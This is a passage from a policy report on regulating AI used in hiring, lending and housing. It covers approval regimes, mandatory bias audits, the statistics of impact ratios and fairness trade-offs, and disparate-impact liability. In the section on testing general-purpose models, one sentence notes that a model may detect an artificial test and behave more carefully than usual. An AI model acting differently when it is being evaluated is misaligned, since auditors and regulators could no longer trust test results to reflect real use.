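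In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Ziad Obermeyer (2025) complained that the FDA's review of health AI wastes time and money. He wanted the agency to measure how well a system predicts outcomes in representative data the system has not seen. His criticism carries weight because he also led the 2019 study of the biased hospital program. But his faster method would catch that kind of bias only if the regulator first made sure that the system was predicting the right outcome.

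AI Now argues that approval could be flexible, with a regulator requiring less evidence for a low-risk product, as the FDA does when it accepts a small trial for a rare disease. The FDA also has faster routes for promising drugs, and 60% of new drugs used at least one of them in 2019. But AI Now reports limited evidence that these routes give patients much extra benefit, and some concern about safety. Its argument is also incomplete because it does not estimate how much the FDA's delays have harmed patients.

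The White House has already yielded to the objection for frontier models. Trump postponed the order in May because he feared it would slow American companies, and the final version cut the review period from up to 90 days to 30, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Lyons argued that mandatory vetting would do little for security while harming innovation and competition (*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, 2026). A year-long trial would be a much greater burden than a 30-day review, and developers now replace their models within months. This is another reason to test products with a stable purpose instead.

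### Capture by companies and by politicians

AI Now acknowledges that the FDA depends on the industry it regulates, citing an estimate that companies' fees pay for 65% of the agency's work. That figure fits the drug program better than the whole agency, which gets a little under half of its budget from fees. The FDA negotiates the fees with the industry every five years and reports to the companies on how it spends them. Scott Gottlieb joined the board of Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as FDA commissioner.

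An AI regulator could also end up depending on Amazon, Microsoft or Google, because its evaluators would probably need to rent computing power from them while judging their AI products. AI Now thinks lawmakers should assume that companies will try to influence the regulator and should design it so that companies can't set its agenda. The group favors a more adversarial relationship between the regulator and companies but has no complete solution to the revolving door, since strict limits on where staff can work afterward can make it hard to hire experts.

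AI Now's leaders remain suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. In April 2026, West said that an OpenAI policy paper sounded favorable to oversight, but that the company had successfully lobbied for an administration hostile to it.

Since the June order, critics have worried at least as much about political control. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody knew what had made the withheld models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The Center for American Progress feared that a president could use the same power to punish opponents, and asked Congress for clear rules. AI Now's report says less about this danger, but notes that the pandemic prompted proposals to make the FDA more independent. AI Now's own proposals for published evidence and written reasons would help, because a company could use these to show a court that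 the regulator had treated a rival differently.

### The cost for small companies

AI Now concedes that the FDA's requirements reduce competition. A trial costs roughly the same however many customers a company has. If the tenant-screening trial cost $2 million, a company that screened a million applicants could recover the money by charging $2 for each, while one that screened 20,000 would have to charge $100. Large landlords could also help a vendor they already know run its trial, while a newcomer might struggle to find landlords willing to take part.

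The law firm ArentFox Schiff similarly argues in *Beyond the Algorithm* that regulating medical software throughout a product's life is creating barriers to entry and concentrating the market. Obermeyer, by contrast, thinks a quick, clear test would help small companies, since a company without a famous name could prove that its product was better. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends mostly on the cost of the test.

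AI Now suggests three modest remedies: matching the evidence to the risk, investing in better tools for tracking software changes, and considering how much unfinished work a startup should have to disclose. It doesn't propose public funding for trials or shared test sites. Congress could add both, and could copy the FDA's practice of waiving the application fee for a qualifying small company's first drug.

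### Products that change after approval

A drug stays the same after approval, but a software company may retrain its AI system every month. If each change required a new trial, the company would either stop improving the product or ignore the rule. AI Now recognizes this problem and wants more active monitoring, but says regulators still need to work out how to do it.

The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical AI. Under guidance finalized in December 2024, a company can describe the changes it expects to make and how it will check them. If the FDA approves this plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, as ArentFox Schiff explains. Under a similar rule, the tenant-screening company could get permission to retrain the score every three months on new rent records, as long as the score's error rates for each group stayed within agreed limits. Replacing the underlying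 model or adding social-media data would require a new application.

The plan would be harder to follow if the screening company used an outside developer's model, because the developer could update the model and change the scores without the screening company doing anything. The regulator would have to require a fixed version, or at least notice of every update. AI Now's proposed documentation rules for model developers would help with notice, but they wouldn't stop a developer from withdrawing the old version.

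Such plans also depend on somebody noticing when a change goes wrong. The FDA has described its own monitoring of devices on the market as "inadequate", according to a government audit quoted in STAT News' *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026). Most AI devices also haven't really gone through drug-style approval. Of the more than 1,200 that the FDA has let onto the market, about 96% came through a route that mainly requires similarity to a product already on sale, usually without new clinical trials.

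### Open-weight models

AI Now's report does not discuss what approval would mean for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A regulator can order a company to shut down a hosted chatbot but can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Approval before release would therefore matter more for open-weight models, but the regulator would know less about how people would use them, and someone could remove a model's safeguards or retrain it after approval.

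The difficulty is much smaller for finished products. If a company built its tenant-screening score on a downloaded model, it would still need approval to sell the score, and the regulator would know who had to meet the conditions. But a landlord who built a score from the same model for private use might escape a law that applied only to sales. AI Now raises the general question of whether a company such as Walmart should count as an AI company because it develops systems for its own use. Congress could apply the rule to anyone who uses a score to choose tenants, but the regulator would then have to supervise thousands of landlords instead of a few dozen vendors.

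## Bias audits before and after deployment

The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, the main federal bill that civil-rights groups support, would require a company to check its own software for plausible harm, hire an outside auditor if it found any, publish the results and check again every year. The company would not have to wait for a regulator's approval. Senator Edward Markey and four other Democrats introduced the current Senate version on 2 December 2025. An earlier version stalled in committee in the previous Congress, according to MeriTalk. Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference, joined the sponsors at the launch, as did the president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025).

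### The procedure in the AI Civil Rights Act

The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) would apply to software that makes decisions about people or helps someone else make them, including decisions on jobs, schooling, housing, utilities, health care, credit, insurance, criminal justice, elections and government benefits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would enforce the bill, could add others of similar importance. The bill has no computing-power threshold and no exemption for small companies, so it would cover a simple résumé screener at a ten-person firm.

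The bill covers government less fully than the list suggests, because it defines a deployer as someone who uses the software commercially. A company that sold predictive-policing software to a city would have a developer's duties, but the police department probably wouldn't have a deployer's.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Before release, the developer considers whether any expected use of the software could plausibly cause harm, which includes any more-than-trivial adverse effect on people because of a protected trait. Each deployer does the same for its own intended use.
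2. A company that finds no plausible harm sends the FTC a record of how it reached that conclusion, and can go ahead.
3. A company that does find plausible harm hires an independent auditor. The developer's auditor examines the design, the training data and any test results for different groups. The deployer's auditor examines the purpose, the data the deployer will feed in and the process that the software will replace. Both look for disparate impact and for less harmful alternatives.
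4. The company takes reasonable measures to prevent the harm. It also certifies that the software is unlikely to cause harm or disparate impact, and that the benefits to the people it affects probably outweigh the harms to them.
5. Every year after launch, the deployer checks whether the software has caused harm. If it has, an independent auditor assesses the year's results, and the deployer sends a summary to the developer within 30 days.
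6. Every year, the developer reviews the summaries from its customers and compares the software's real performance with the earlier tests.

It makes sense for both the developer and the employer to do some of the testing, because an employer's cutoff can make an otherwise acceptable model discriminate. The developer's yearly review could also help find the cause of a disparity. If 30 employers report the same one, the model is probably the cause, but if only one does, that employer's settings are more likely to be.

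The certification counts only benefits to the people the software affects, so it is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks. An employer couldn't justify wrongly rejecting applicants by pointing to the money it saved on recruiters.

Developers would have to give deployers the information deployers need for their own evaluations. They would also have to cooperate with a deployer's auditor or supply an independent report. Contracts between the two companies would have to include a method for giving notice of material changes, and neither company could use a contract to escape its duties. A material change would require a new evaluation, though the company could limit the first step of that evaluation to the effects of the change.

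The bill would also forbid a company from knowingly offering software for a consequential decision that its evaluation hadn't covered. This could affect chatbot developers, because the bill covers anyone whose algorithm is "reasonably likely" to play a part in such decisions. A chatbot developer might have to evaluate its model for hiring, lending and medical triage, or prohibit customers from using it for those purposes. An employer that used the chatbot to screen applicants anyway would take on a developer's duties.

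Within 30 days of completing a full evaluation or assessment, the company would send it to the FTC and publish a summary. The FTC would later put the documents in a searchable public database, leaving out trade secrets, personal data and anything else the agency could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act. The FRONTIER Act is much less open because it entirely exempts assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act. Companies would also have to warn readers that an audit "does not guarantee that this algorithm is safe".

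The weakest point is that an outside audit depends on the deployer's own finding. The bill's text requires the yearly audit only if the deployer identifies harm that has occurred, although MeriTalk's summary suggests that likely harm would be enough. An employer that looked carelessly could find nothing and file a short statement. The FTC would have two years to specify what companies must consider and could hire up to 500 more people for this work. If 100,000 deployers each filed one finding a year, that would be 200 findings per new employee, in addition to any complaints they investigated.

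The auditors would also depend on their clients, because the bill lets the company choose and pay its auditor, though it excludes anyone who helped develop or use the software or has another financial interest in the company. The bill doesn't require auditors to be licensed, so they would face less official scrutiny than the FRONTIER Act's IVOs. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests an alternative, in which the FTC would assign auditors and pay them from a common fund.

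### What the Leadership Conference asks of companies and Congress

The Leadership Conference has also published a voluntary guide for companies, the Center for Civil Rights and Technology's *The Innovation Framework* (2025). The center consulted developers, deployers and advocacy groups on the draft. The framework's ten "pillars" range from choosing a suitable use to monitoring after launch.

Its seventh pillar divides bias testing much as the bill does. Developers should assess their designs before launch and again when customers report back, while deployers should assess their intended use and later check whether unjustified harm occurred. An organization that can't reduce the harm should retire the system. The framework also advises companies to pay the communities they consult and to bring the finished product back to them. But it doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use, how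 many cases to test or how large a disparity is too large, so two companies could both follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025) wants Congress to go beyond voluntary testing. In a September 2025 letter to a House subcommittee, it asked for laws requiring companies to assess systems used in consequential decisions, with independent audits to make sure they do.

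In July 2026, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and its co-signers demanded mandatory third-party audits. Taken literally, their demand goes further than the bill because it has no exception for companies that find no plausible harm. Their letter doesn't mention the bill or specify how often audits should happen, who should pay for them or whether small employers should be exempt. The signers may well have been willing to accept the bill's two stages.

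### Calculating an impact ratio and allowing for chance

Suppose an employer's screening tool selects 120 of 400 white applicants and 66 of 300 Black applicants. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the impact ratio is 22 ÷ 30, or 0.73. This is below the four-fifths (0.8) guideline that federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough test for discrimination in hiring.

An auditor should then ask whether chance could explain the gap. The usual method is a two-proportion test:

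- Across both groups, the tool selected 186 of 700 applicants, or 26.6%.
- If both groups really had that chance of selection, the gap between their rates would still vary from one batch of applicants to the next. Its standard error, a measure of that variation, is √(0.266 × 0.734 × (1/400 + 1/300)), or about 0.034.
- Dividing the actual gap of 0.08 by 0.034 gives a z-score of about 2.4.

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 2% of the time. Statisticians usually treat a probability under 5%, or a z-score beyond about 2, as significant.

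| Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 of 400 (30%) | 66 of 300 (22%) | 0.73 | 2.4 |
| 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 30,000 of 100,000 (30%) | 29,000 of 100,000 (29%) | 0.97 | 4.9 |

The employer with 70 applicants has a worse ratio but much weaker evidence of bias. Chance would produce a gap that large about a third of the time, and selecting two more people from group B would have raised the ratio to 0.89. Seventy applicants are too few to tell whether the tool is fair. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between selection rates of 30% and 22%, an auditor would need about 470 applicants in each group.

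With 200,000 applicants, chance alone would very rarely produce even a one-point gap. The z-score doesn't measure whether that gap is large enough to matter. Group B would have had 1,000 more selections at group A's rate, even though the ratio of 0.97 looks harmless.

The ratio can also change greatly if the auditor counts failures instead of successes. The Innovation Framework praises Airbnb for measuring how often guests of different races succeed in booking a home. At first, Black guests succeeded 91.4% of the time and white guests 94.1%, a ratio of 0.97, which is close to parity. But Black guests failed 8.6% of the time and white guests 5.9%, so Black guests were 46% more likely to fail. By 2023, every group's success rate was above 94%, although disparities remained.

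Neither the ratio nor the z-score shows why a gap exists. Suppose a company selects half the applicants for warehouse jobs and a tenth of those for office jobs, whatever their race. If 300 white and 100 Black people apply to the warehouse, and 100 white and 300 Black people apply to the office, the overall selection rates are 40% and 20%. The ratio is 0.5 even though the company selected both groups at the same rate for each job. An auditor would have to analyze each job separately to see this, then ask why Black applicants applied mostly to the office. A good ratio can also mislead, since a tool that picks applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 but reject many of the best ones.

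### Why a system can't satisfy every measure of fairness

An impact ratio compares selection rates. An auditor could instead compare error rates, such as how often a lender's software rejects people who would have repaid. A third option is to check calibration, or whether a given score corresponds to the same probability for every group. If an 80% score means an 80% chance of repayment for white borrowers, it should mean the same for Black borrowers.

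These measures generally conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning that the outcome the software predicts is more common in one group than in the other. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 800 in group A and 600 in group B would repay. In both groups, the software approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't.

| | Group A | Group B |
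|---|---|---|
| Approved and would repay | 720 | 540 |
| Approved and would default | 40 | 80 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 62% |
| Share of approved borrowers who default | 5.3% | 12.9% |

The two groups have equal error rates but different approval rates. An approved borrower from group B is also more than twice as likely to default as one from the other group. If the lender raised its standards for group B until the default rates matched, it would also reject more group B applicants who would have repaid, and the error rates would no longer be equal.

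The lender could equalize approval rates only by making mistakes. To approve 70% of each group, for example, it would have to reject 100 people in group A who would repay and approve 100 in group B who would default. Software that made no errors would approve the 800 people in group A and the 600 in group B who would repay, and its impact ratio of 0.75 would fail the four-fifths guideline.

The conflict became famous in 2016, when the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether defendants would commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labeled 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23.5% of white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for either race, a property called calibration. Both claims were broadly right. That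 year, Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that no score can have both calibration and equal error rates unless the groups have the same base rate or the predictions are perfect.

The base rates may be wrong or unfair, for example when arrest records reflect where the police patrol. If an employer defines a good applicant as someone who resembles past hires, equal error rates only mean the tool copies past hiring equally well for every group. An auditor therefore has to examine what the tool predicts before choosing how to compare its errors.

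Statistics can't determine which measure of bias matters most, because the choice determines who is harmed by the software's mistakes. Congress or a regulator should choose the measure for each kind of decision, after hearing from the people the software evaluates and before any company knows its results. If companies or the auditors they pay choose, they can calculate several measures and publish the one that looks best. The AI Civil Rights Act requires an auditor to describe the metrics the developer used but doesn't specify which should take priority. The FTC could specify this through its rulemaking power.

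In hiring, employers can calculate selection rates much more easily than error rates, because they often don't know how rejected applicants would have performed. Congress banned employers in 1991 from setting a lower cutoff for one race, so an employer trying to equalize rates across races would have to change its criteria for everyone, for example by dropping a requirement that doesn't predict performance.

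### Testing a general-purpose model with matched prompts

The developer of a general-purpose model can't calculate an impact ratio from real decisions before launch, because nobody has yet used the model to select people. Researchers instead use matched prompts that differ only in a name or trait, as Gao and colleagues did with résumés.

A tester might write 1,000 résumés and make two copies of each, one with a distinctively white name and the other with a distinctively Black name. The model judges each copy separately. Suppose it gives these answers:

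- It would interview both applicants in 300 pairs and neither in 620.
- It would interview only the white-named applicant in 50 pairs.
- It would interview only the Black-named applicant in 30 pairs.

The interview rates are 35% and 33%, a ratio of 0.94. An ordinary two-proportion test gives a z-score of only 0.9, but it ignores the matching. The 920 pairs with the same answer contain no information about favoritism, so only the other 80 matter. If names made no difference, those 80 should split about evenly, and a split of 50 to 30 gives a z-score of (50 − 30) ÷ √80, or 2.2. Matching reveals a small effect that an impact ratio would probably miss. It also gives stronger evidence that the names caused the difference, because the applicants in each pair have the same qualifications.

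The method's main limit is that it finds only the effect of whatever the tester changes. Suppose a model rejects everyone who has spent a year out of work. It will treat matched male and female applicants identically, because both résumés have the same gap. But if more women than men take a year off to care for children, the model will reject more women in practice. A matched test would miss this disparity, which is the kind of harm that disparate-impact law addresses.

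A name is also an imperfect signal of race because it may suggest a person's age, class or religion, so testers need many names and should check what people infer from them. Some traits are harder to vary. Adding "uses a wheelchair" to a résumé changes both the applicant's disability status and how much they have disclosed, and an employer can't test how a video-interview system evaluates people with speech impairments just by changing a word.

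Audit results may not carry over to real use. An employer may give the model different instructions, use a newer version, or ask for rankings instead of ratings. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, switching from ratings to rankings mattered about as much as the names did. A model may also detect an artificial test and respond more carefully than usual. Testers can reduce these problems by using the employer's instructions and real résumés with the names removed, and by repeating the test after each update. The employer would still need to measure what happens to its actual applicants.

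### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has the longest experience with mandatory bias audits of hiring software. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation.

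The audit consists mostly of selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. That can be a poor guide to whom an employer selects, because the employer's cutoff may be much higher. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might face a lawsuit under other laws.

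For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not conclude that the remaining employers were breaking the law, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report doesn't use such a tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is ignoring the law. The city's rules made it easier for employers to decide that they were exempt by covering a tool only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrides human judgment. An employer whose recruiter glances at each score could plausibly claim that its tool isn't covered.

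Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, but found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They note that some auditors who carried out these audits don't consider them full evaluations of a hiring tool.

The official review was harsher. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one breach among 32 companies. State auditors found 17 potential breaches at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Nobody has established that all 17 were breaches, but the difference is too large for a few borderline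 cases to explain.

The city had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a statement from the Comptroller that the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. An agency that looks for violations by reading published audits will miss employers that publish nothing. Complaints can't fill the gap if applicants don't know that software rejected them. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

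The law may still have changed some employers' behavior. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some had avoided the tools, even without active enforcement. Avoiding them could help applicants if the tools were biased, but not if the recruiters who replaced them were more biased. None of these reviews measured whether hiring in the city became fairer, so New York's experience is better evidence about enforcing an audit law than about the value of audits.

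### Colorado's retreat from impact assessments

Colorado's 2024 law would have gone further, requiring developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI, and deployers to carry out impact assessments in several fields besides hiring. It never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and the governor signed it on 14 May. The final votes were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

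The replacement removes the duty to prevent discrimination by algorithms, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, along with the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It does not require bias audits. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead gives rights to individuals:

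- A deployer must give notice before software materially influences a decision about a person's job, schooling, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits.
- If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to explain the software's role.
- The person can ask to correct inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a trained human with the power to change the decision reconsider it.

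Colorado's notice requirement is valuable because rejected applicants would know from the start whether software had scored them, which the parties in *Mobley v. Workday* still dispute. Human review could correct a mistake in one person's file. But neither notice nor review is likely to reveal a pattern. Each of the 234 Black applicants whom the tool rejected in the earlier example might get a reasonable explanation, but none would learn that white applicants had a higher selection rate. The law requires companies to keep records for three years, but only those needed to show that they complied, which don't necessarily include anyone's race.

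Enforcement will also be limited. Only the state attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The duties start on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay them, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected them to start on time. The attorney general published draft rules in October and held a hearing on the 26th. At the hearing, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules, while the US Chamber of Commerce asked for a year's delay.

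Other states have adopted similar measures. Amendments to Illinois' Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, require employers to give notice when they use AI and prohibit them from using it to discriminate, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). California's new rules, which also take effect on 1 January, may encourage some testing indirectly. According to Zweifel-Keegan, businesses must generally let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human, but some hiring tools are exempt if they work as intended without unlawful discrimination. An employer relying on this exemption would be wise to have audit results to support it.

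### Weak audits, missing data and cost

Some accountability groups have warned for years that weak audits can do harm. In 2023, AI Now argued that relying on audits could strengthen the technology industry and distract from firmer limits on what companies may do. Its proposed ban on fully automated hiring would make audits of such systems irrelevant. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* praised Local Law 144 for making employers account for how their systems treat the actual population of job seekers. The city's final rules fall short of that standard because they sometimes let an employer rely on other employers' data or on invented test data.

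Pooled data can hide a large disparity at one employer. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, and each has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants. All ten select 30% of the white applicants. Nine also select 30% of the Black applicants, but the tenth uses a different setting and selects 15%. The pooled impact ratio is 0.95, while the ratio at the tenth employer is 0.5.

However, requiring every employer to get its own audit would be expensive for small ones. If an audit cost $20,000, an employer with 50,000 applicants would pay 40 cents per applicant, while one with 70 applicants would pay $286 per applicant and probably learn nothing from so few. The most sensible compromise is for vendors to pay for audits of their customers' combined data, with separate results for large employers and for each common setting. Small employers would then only need to report their settings and results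 to the vendor.

Business groups argue that governments impose such rules without knowing what they cost. Writing for the Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado had not published any quantitative estimate of its rules' costs to businesses. The complaint is fair, and it applies even more to the AI Civil Rights Act, whose audits would probably cost more than Colorado's notices. Not knowing the cost is a reason to estimate it and phase in the duties, but it does not justify assuming that the cost exceeds the benefit.

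Missing demographic data is a harder problem. Many applicants decline to state their race, and federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask about it except for mortgages. Suppose the employer that selected 120 of 400 white and 66 of 300 Black applicants had another 100 applicants who gave no race, and the tool selected 30 of them. If all 30 were white and the other 70 were Black, the true impact ratio would be 0.51. If all 30 were Black and the other 70 were white, Black applicants would have had the higher selection rate. New York's rules leave such people out of the calculation but require the employer to report their number.

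Auditors can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but the estimates are often wrong for individuals and can distort the measured gap. Companies can also collect the data from users with privacy protections. The Innovation Framework describes how Apple asks people who add an identity card to their phones to share their age, sex, race if available, and apparent skin tone. Apple combines the answers in a way that protects individuals' identities, then checks whether verification fails more often for some groups. Sharing is voluntary, so the people who agree may not be typical. The framework tells companies to collect no more personal data than they need, but an audit is a legitimate need if the company keeps the data away from the people and software making the decisions.

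Missing data will limit audits even more for traits other than race, ethnicity and sex, the only ones Local Law 144 covers. The AI Civil Rights Act also protects disability, religion, income level and many others. Employers rarely have reliable records of these, and some groups will be too small for a meaningful ratio. Under the bill, a developer without the data would have to describe what it did instead, such as interviewing disabled applicants or watching them use the software.

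Audits can easily become a formality if, as under New York's law, companies don't have to act on a bad result. The AI Civil Rights Act would require them to reduce the harm an auditor finds. It is less likely to catch employers that stay silent, since a company that wrongly decided it had no covered software would file nothing. But the bill would also require developers to keep their contracts with deployers for ten years, so the FTC could ask a vendor for its customer list, compare it with the filings, and start by investigating the employers that appear only on the list.

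## Legal liability and privacy rules as the means of enforcement

An employer in New York City can keep using hiring software that does badly in its bias audit. The audit helps rejected applicants only if another law lets them or a government agency make the employer change. Chiraag Bains, a civil-rights lawyer who worked in the Biden White House, argued in Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination* that policymakers should make liability for disparate impact their top priority, ahead of audits and disclosure. Bains (2026) adds in *When Machines Discriminate*, a report for the Leadership Conference, that the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to test their software before it hurts anyone.

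### A claim against an AI lender

Suppose an online lender uses an AI model to predict who will repay a $10,000 personal loan. Among applicants who meet its income requirement, it approves 7,000 of 10,000 white applicants (70%) and 1,100 of 2,000 Black applicants (55%). The Supreme Court developed a three-step test for disparate impact in employment cases, and courts have used similar tests for housing and credit:

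1. A rejected applicant shows that the lender's method disproportionately harms Black applicants. She must compare qualified applicants, not the general population, and the gap must be statistically significant. A gap of 15 points among 12,000 people easily is. Her expert traces much of it to one input, the average admission-test score at each applicant's college.
2. The lender has to prove that its method serves a legitimate business need. It shows that 4% of its borrowers default, compared with 6% under its old system. Bains thinks companies acting in good faith usually get past this step.
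3. The applicant can still win by showing that another method would meet the same need with less harm. Her expert retrains the model without the college scores and has it approve the same number of people. It approves 6,860 white applicants (68.6%) and 1,240 Black applicants (62%), and defaults rise from 324 to 332.

The case would then depend on those eight extra defaults. If each one cost $6,000, the alternative model would cost the lender $48,000 on $81 million of loans. The applicant would argue that the two models are equally effective, while the lender would argue that the alternative is worse.

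Upstart, a company that uses AI to make student loans, had a similar dispute with an independent monitor, according to The Leadership Conference's *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, a chapter of Bains's report. Upstart had already stopped using average test scores at applicants' colleges after advocates complained. The monitor found that the model still approved Black applicants at lower rates and identified changes that would reduce the gap. Upstart refused to make them because they would make the model less accurate. The monitor considered the loss of accuracy too small to matter in practice and believed a court would require the changes.

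Software makes the third step easier for plaintiffs than it was in 1971. Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, so an expert can look for a fairer one by retraining the model many times, which can't be done with a human loan officer.

### Why proof of intent would usually fail

If the applicant had to prove intent, she would need evidence that the lender used college scores because they would exclude Black people. The lender's engineers could truthfully say that the scores helped to predict repayment. Even knowing about the gap might not make the lender liable. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that officials must have acted because of a rule's effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. By that standard, a lender could commission an audit, see the 15-point gap and keep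 the model to save $48,000 without intending to discriminate.

A deliberate choice may not be enough either. A renter and a housing nonprofit sued Harbor Group, a property company whose chatbot automatically rejected people with housing vouchers. Somebody had configured it to do so, but the Fair Housing Act doesn't prohibit discrimination based on source of income. The plaintiffs therefore had to argue that the practice disproportionately harmed Black renters, who are more likely to have vouchers. Harbor Group settled and agreed to stop rejecting voucher holders.

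The FTC thinks claims of intentional discrimination are sufficient. Its August 2026 *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* quotes Justice Samuel Alito's remark that judges have decades of experience "sniffing out pretext". That experience is useful when managers leave revealing emails or keep changing their explanations. A model trained on repayment records may leave no such evidence, because nobody involved needs to have been prejudiced.

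In its July letter, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that requiring proof of intent would encourage companies to stay ignorant of their systems' faults. This is a good argument, but disparate-impact liability can discourage testing too, since a plaintiff may demand the results and use them in court. Mandatory audits would remove the option not to test, which is one reason to want both audits and liability.

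### The federal retreat since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing disparate-impact rules and to begin repealing them. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money, without first asking for public comment. The Transportation Department rescinded part of its civil-rights regulations in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). On 7 August, the FTC gave up disparate-impact claims and stopped monitoring three settlements with car dealers. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) lists seven other agencies that have dropped the doctrine, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

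Agencies can't repeal statutes, however, so the consequences differ from one field to another.

| Field | Statute | Federal action | Can a harmed person still claim disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Title VII | The EEOC has stopped enforcing it | Yes, Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991 |
| Homes and mortgages | Fair Housing Act | The housing department proposed repealing its rule in January 2026 | Yes, the Supreme Court allowed such claims in 2015 |
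| Loans of all kinds | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The consumer bureau's new rule denies that the act covers it | Disputed |
| Programs with federal funding | Title VI | The Justice Department repealed its rules | No, the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that only the government could enforce such rules |

The table helps explain why the groups want people to be able to sue for themselves. *Mobley v. Workday* can continue without the EEOC because it is a private lawsuit. Private plaintiffs could never enforce the disparate-impact rules under Title VI, so the government's withdrawal leaves nobody to enforce them.

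Personal loans are the most uncertain case. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognized an "effects test" for discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Under the new wording, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to help or harm a group. The National Consumer Law Center explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that a plaintiff would now have to persuade a court to reject the bureau's reading of the Act.

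The bureau's best argument is the text of the act. Title VII prohibits practices that "adversely affect" employees because of race, and the Fair Housing Act prohibits making housing "unavailable", while the lending act bans discrimination on the basis of race and other traits without similar wording about effects. In an opinion for the FTC, the Justice Department wrote that disparate impact is not the default interpretation of antidiscrimination statutes. NCLC relies on legislative history. Congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed the effects test for credit, and Congress later amended the act several times without objecting to the regulation. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under Biden, said in 2024 that every court to consider the question had accepted disparate-impact claims under the act. But the Supreme Court has never decided the question, and its current majority gives more weight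 to text than to committee reports.

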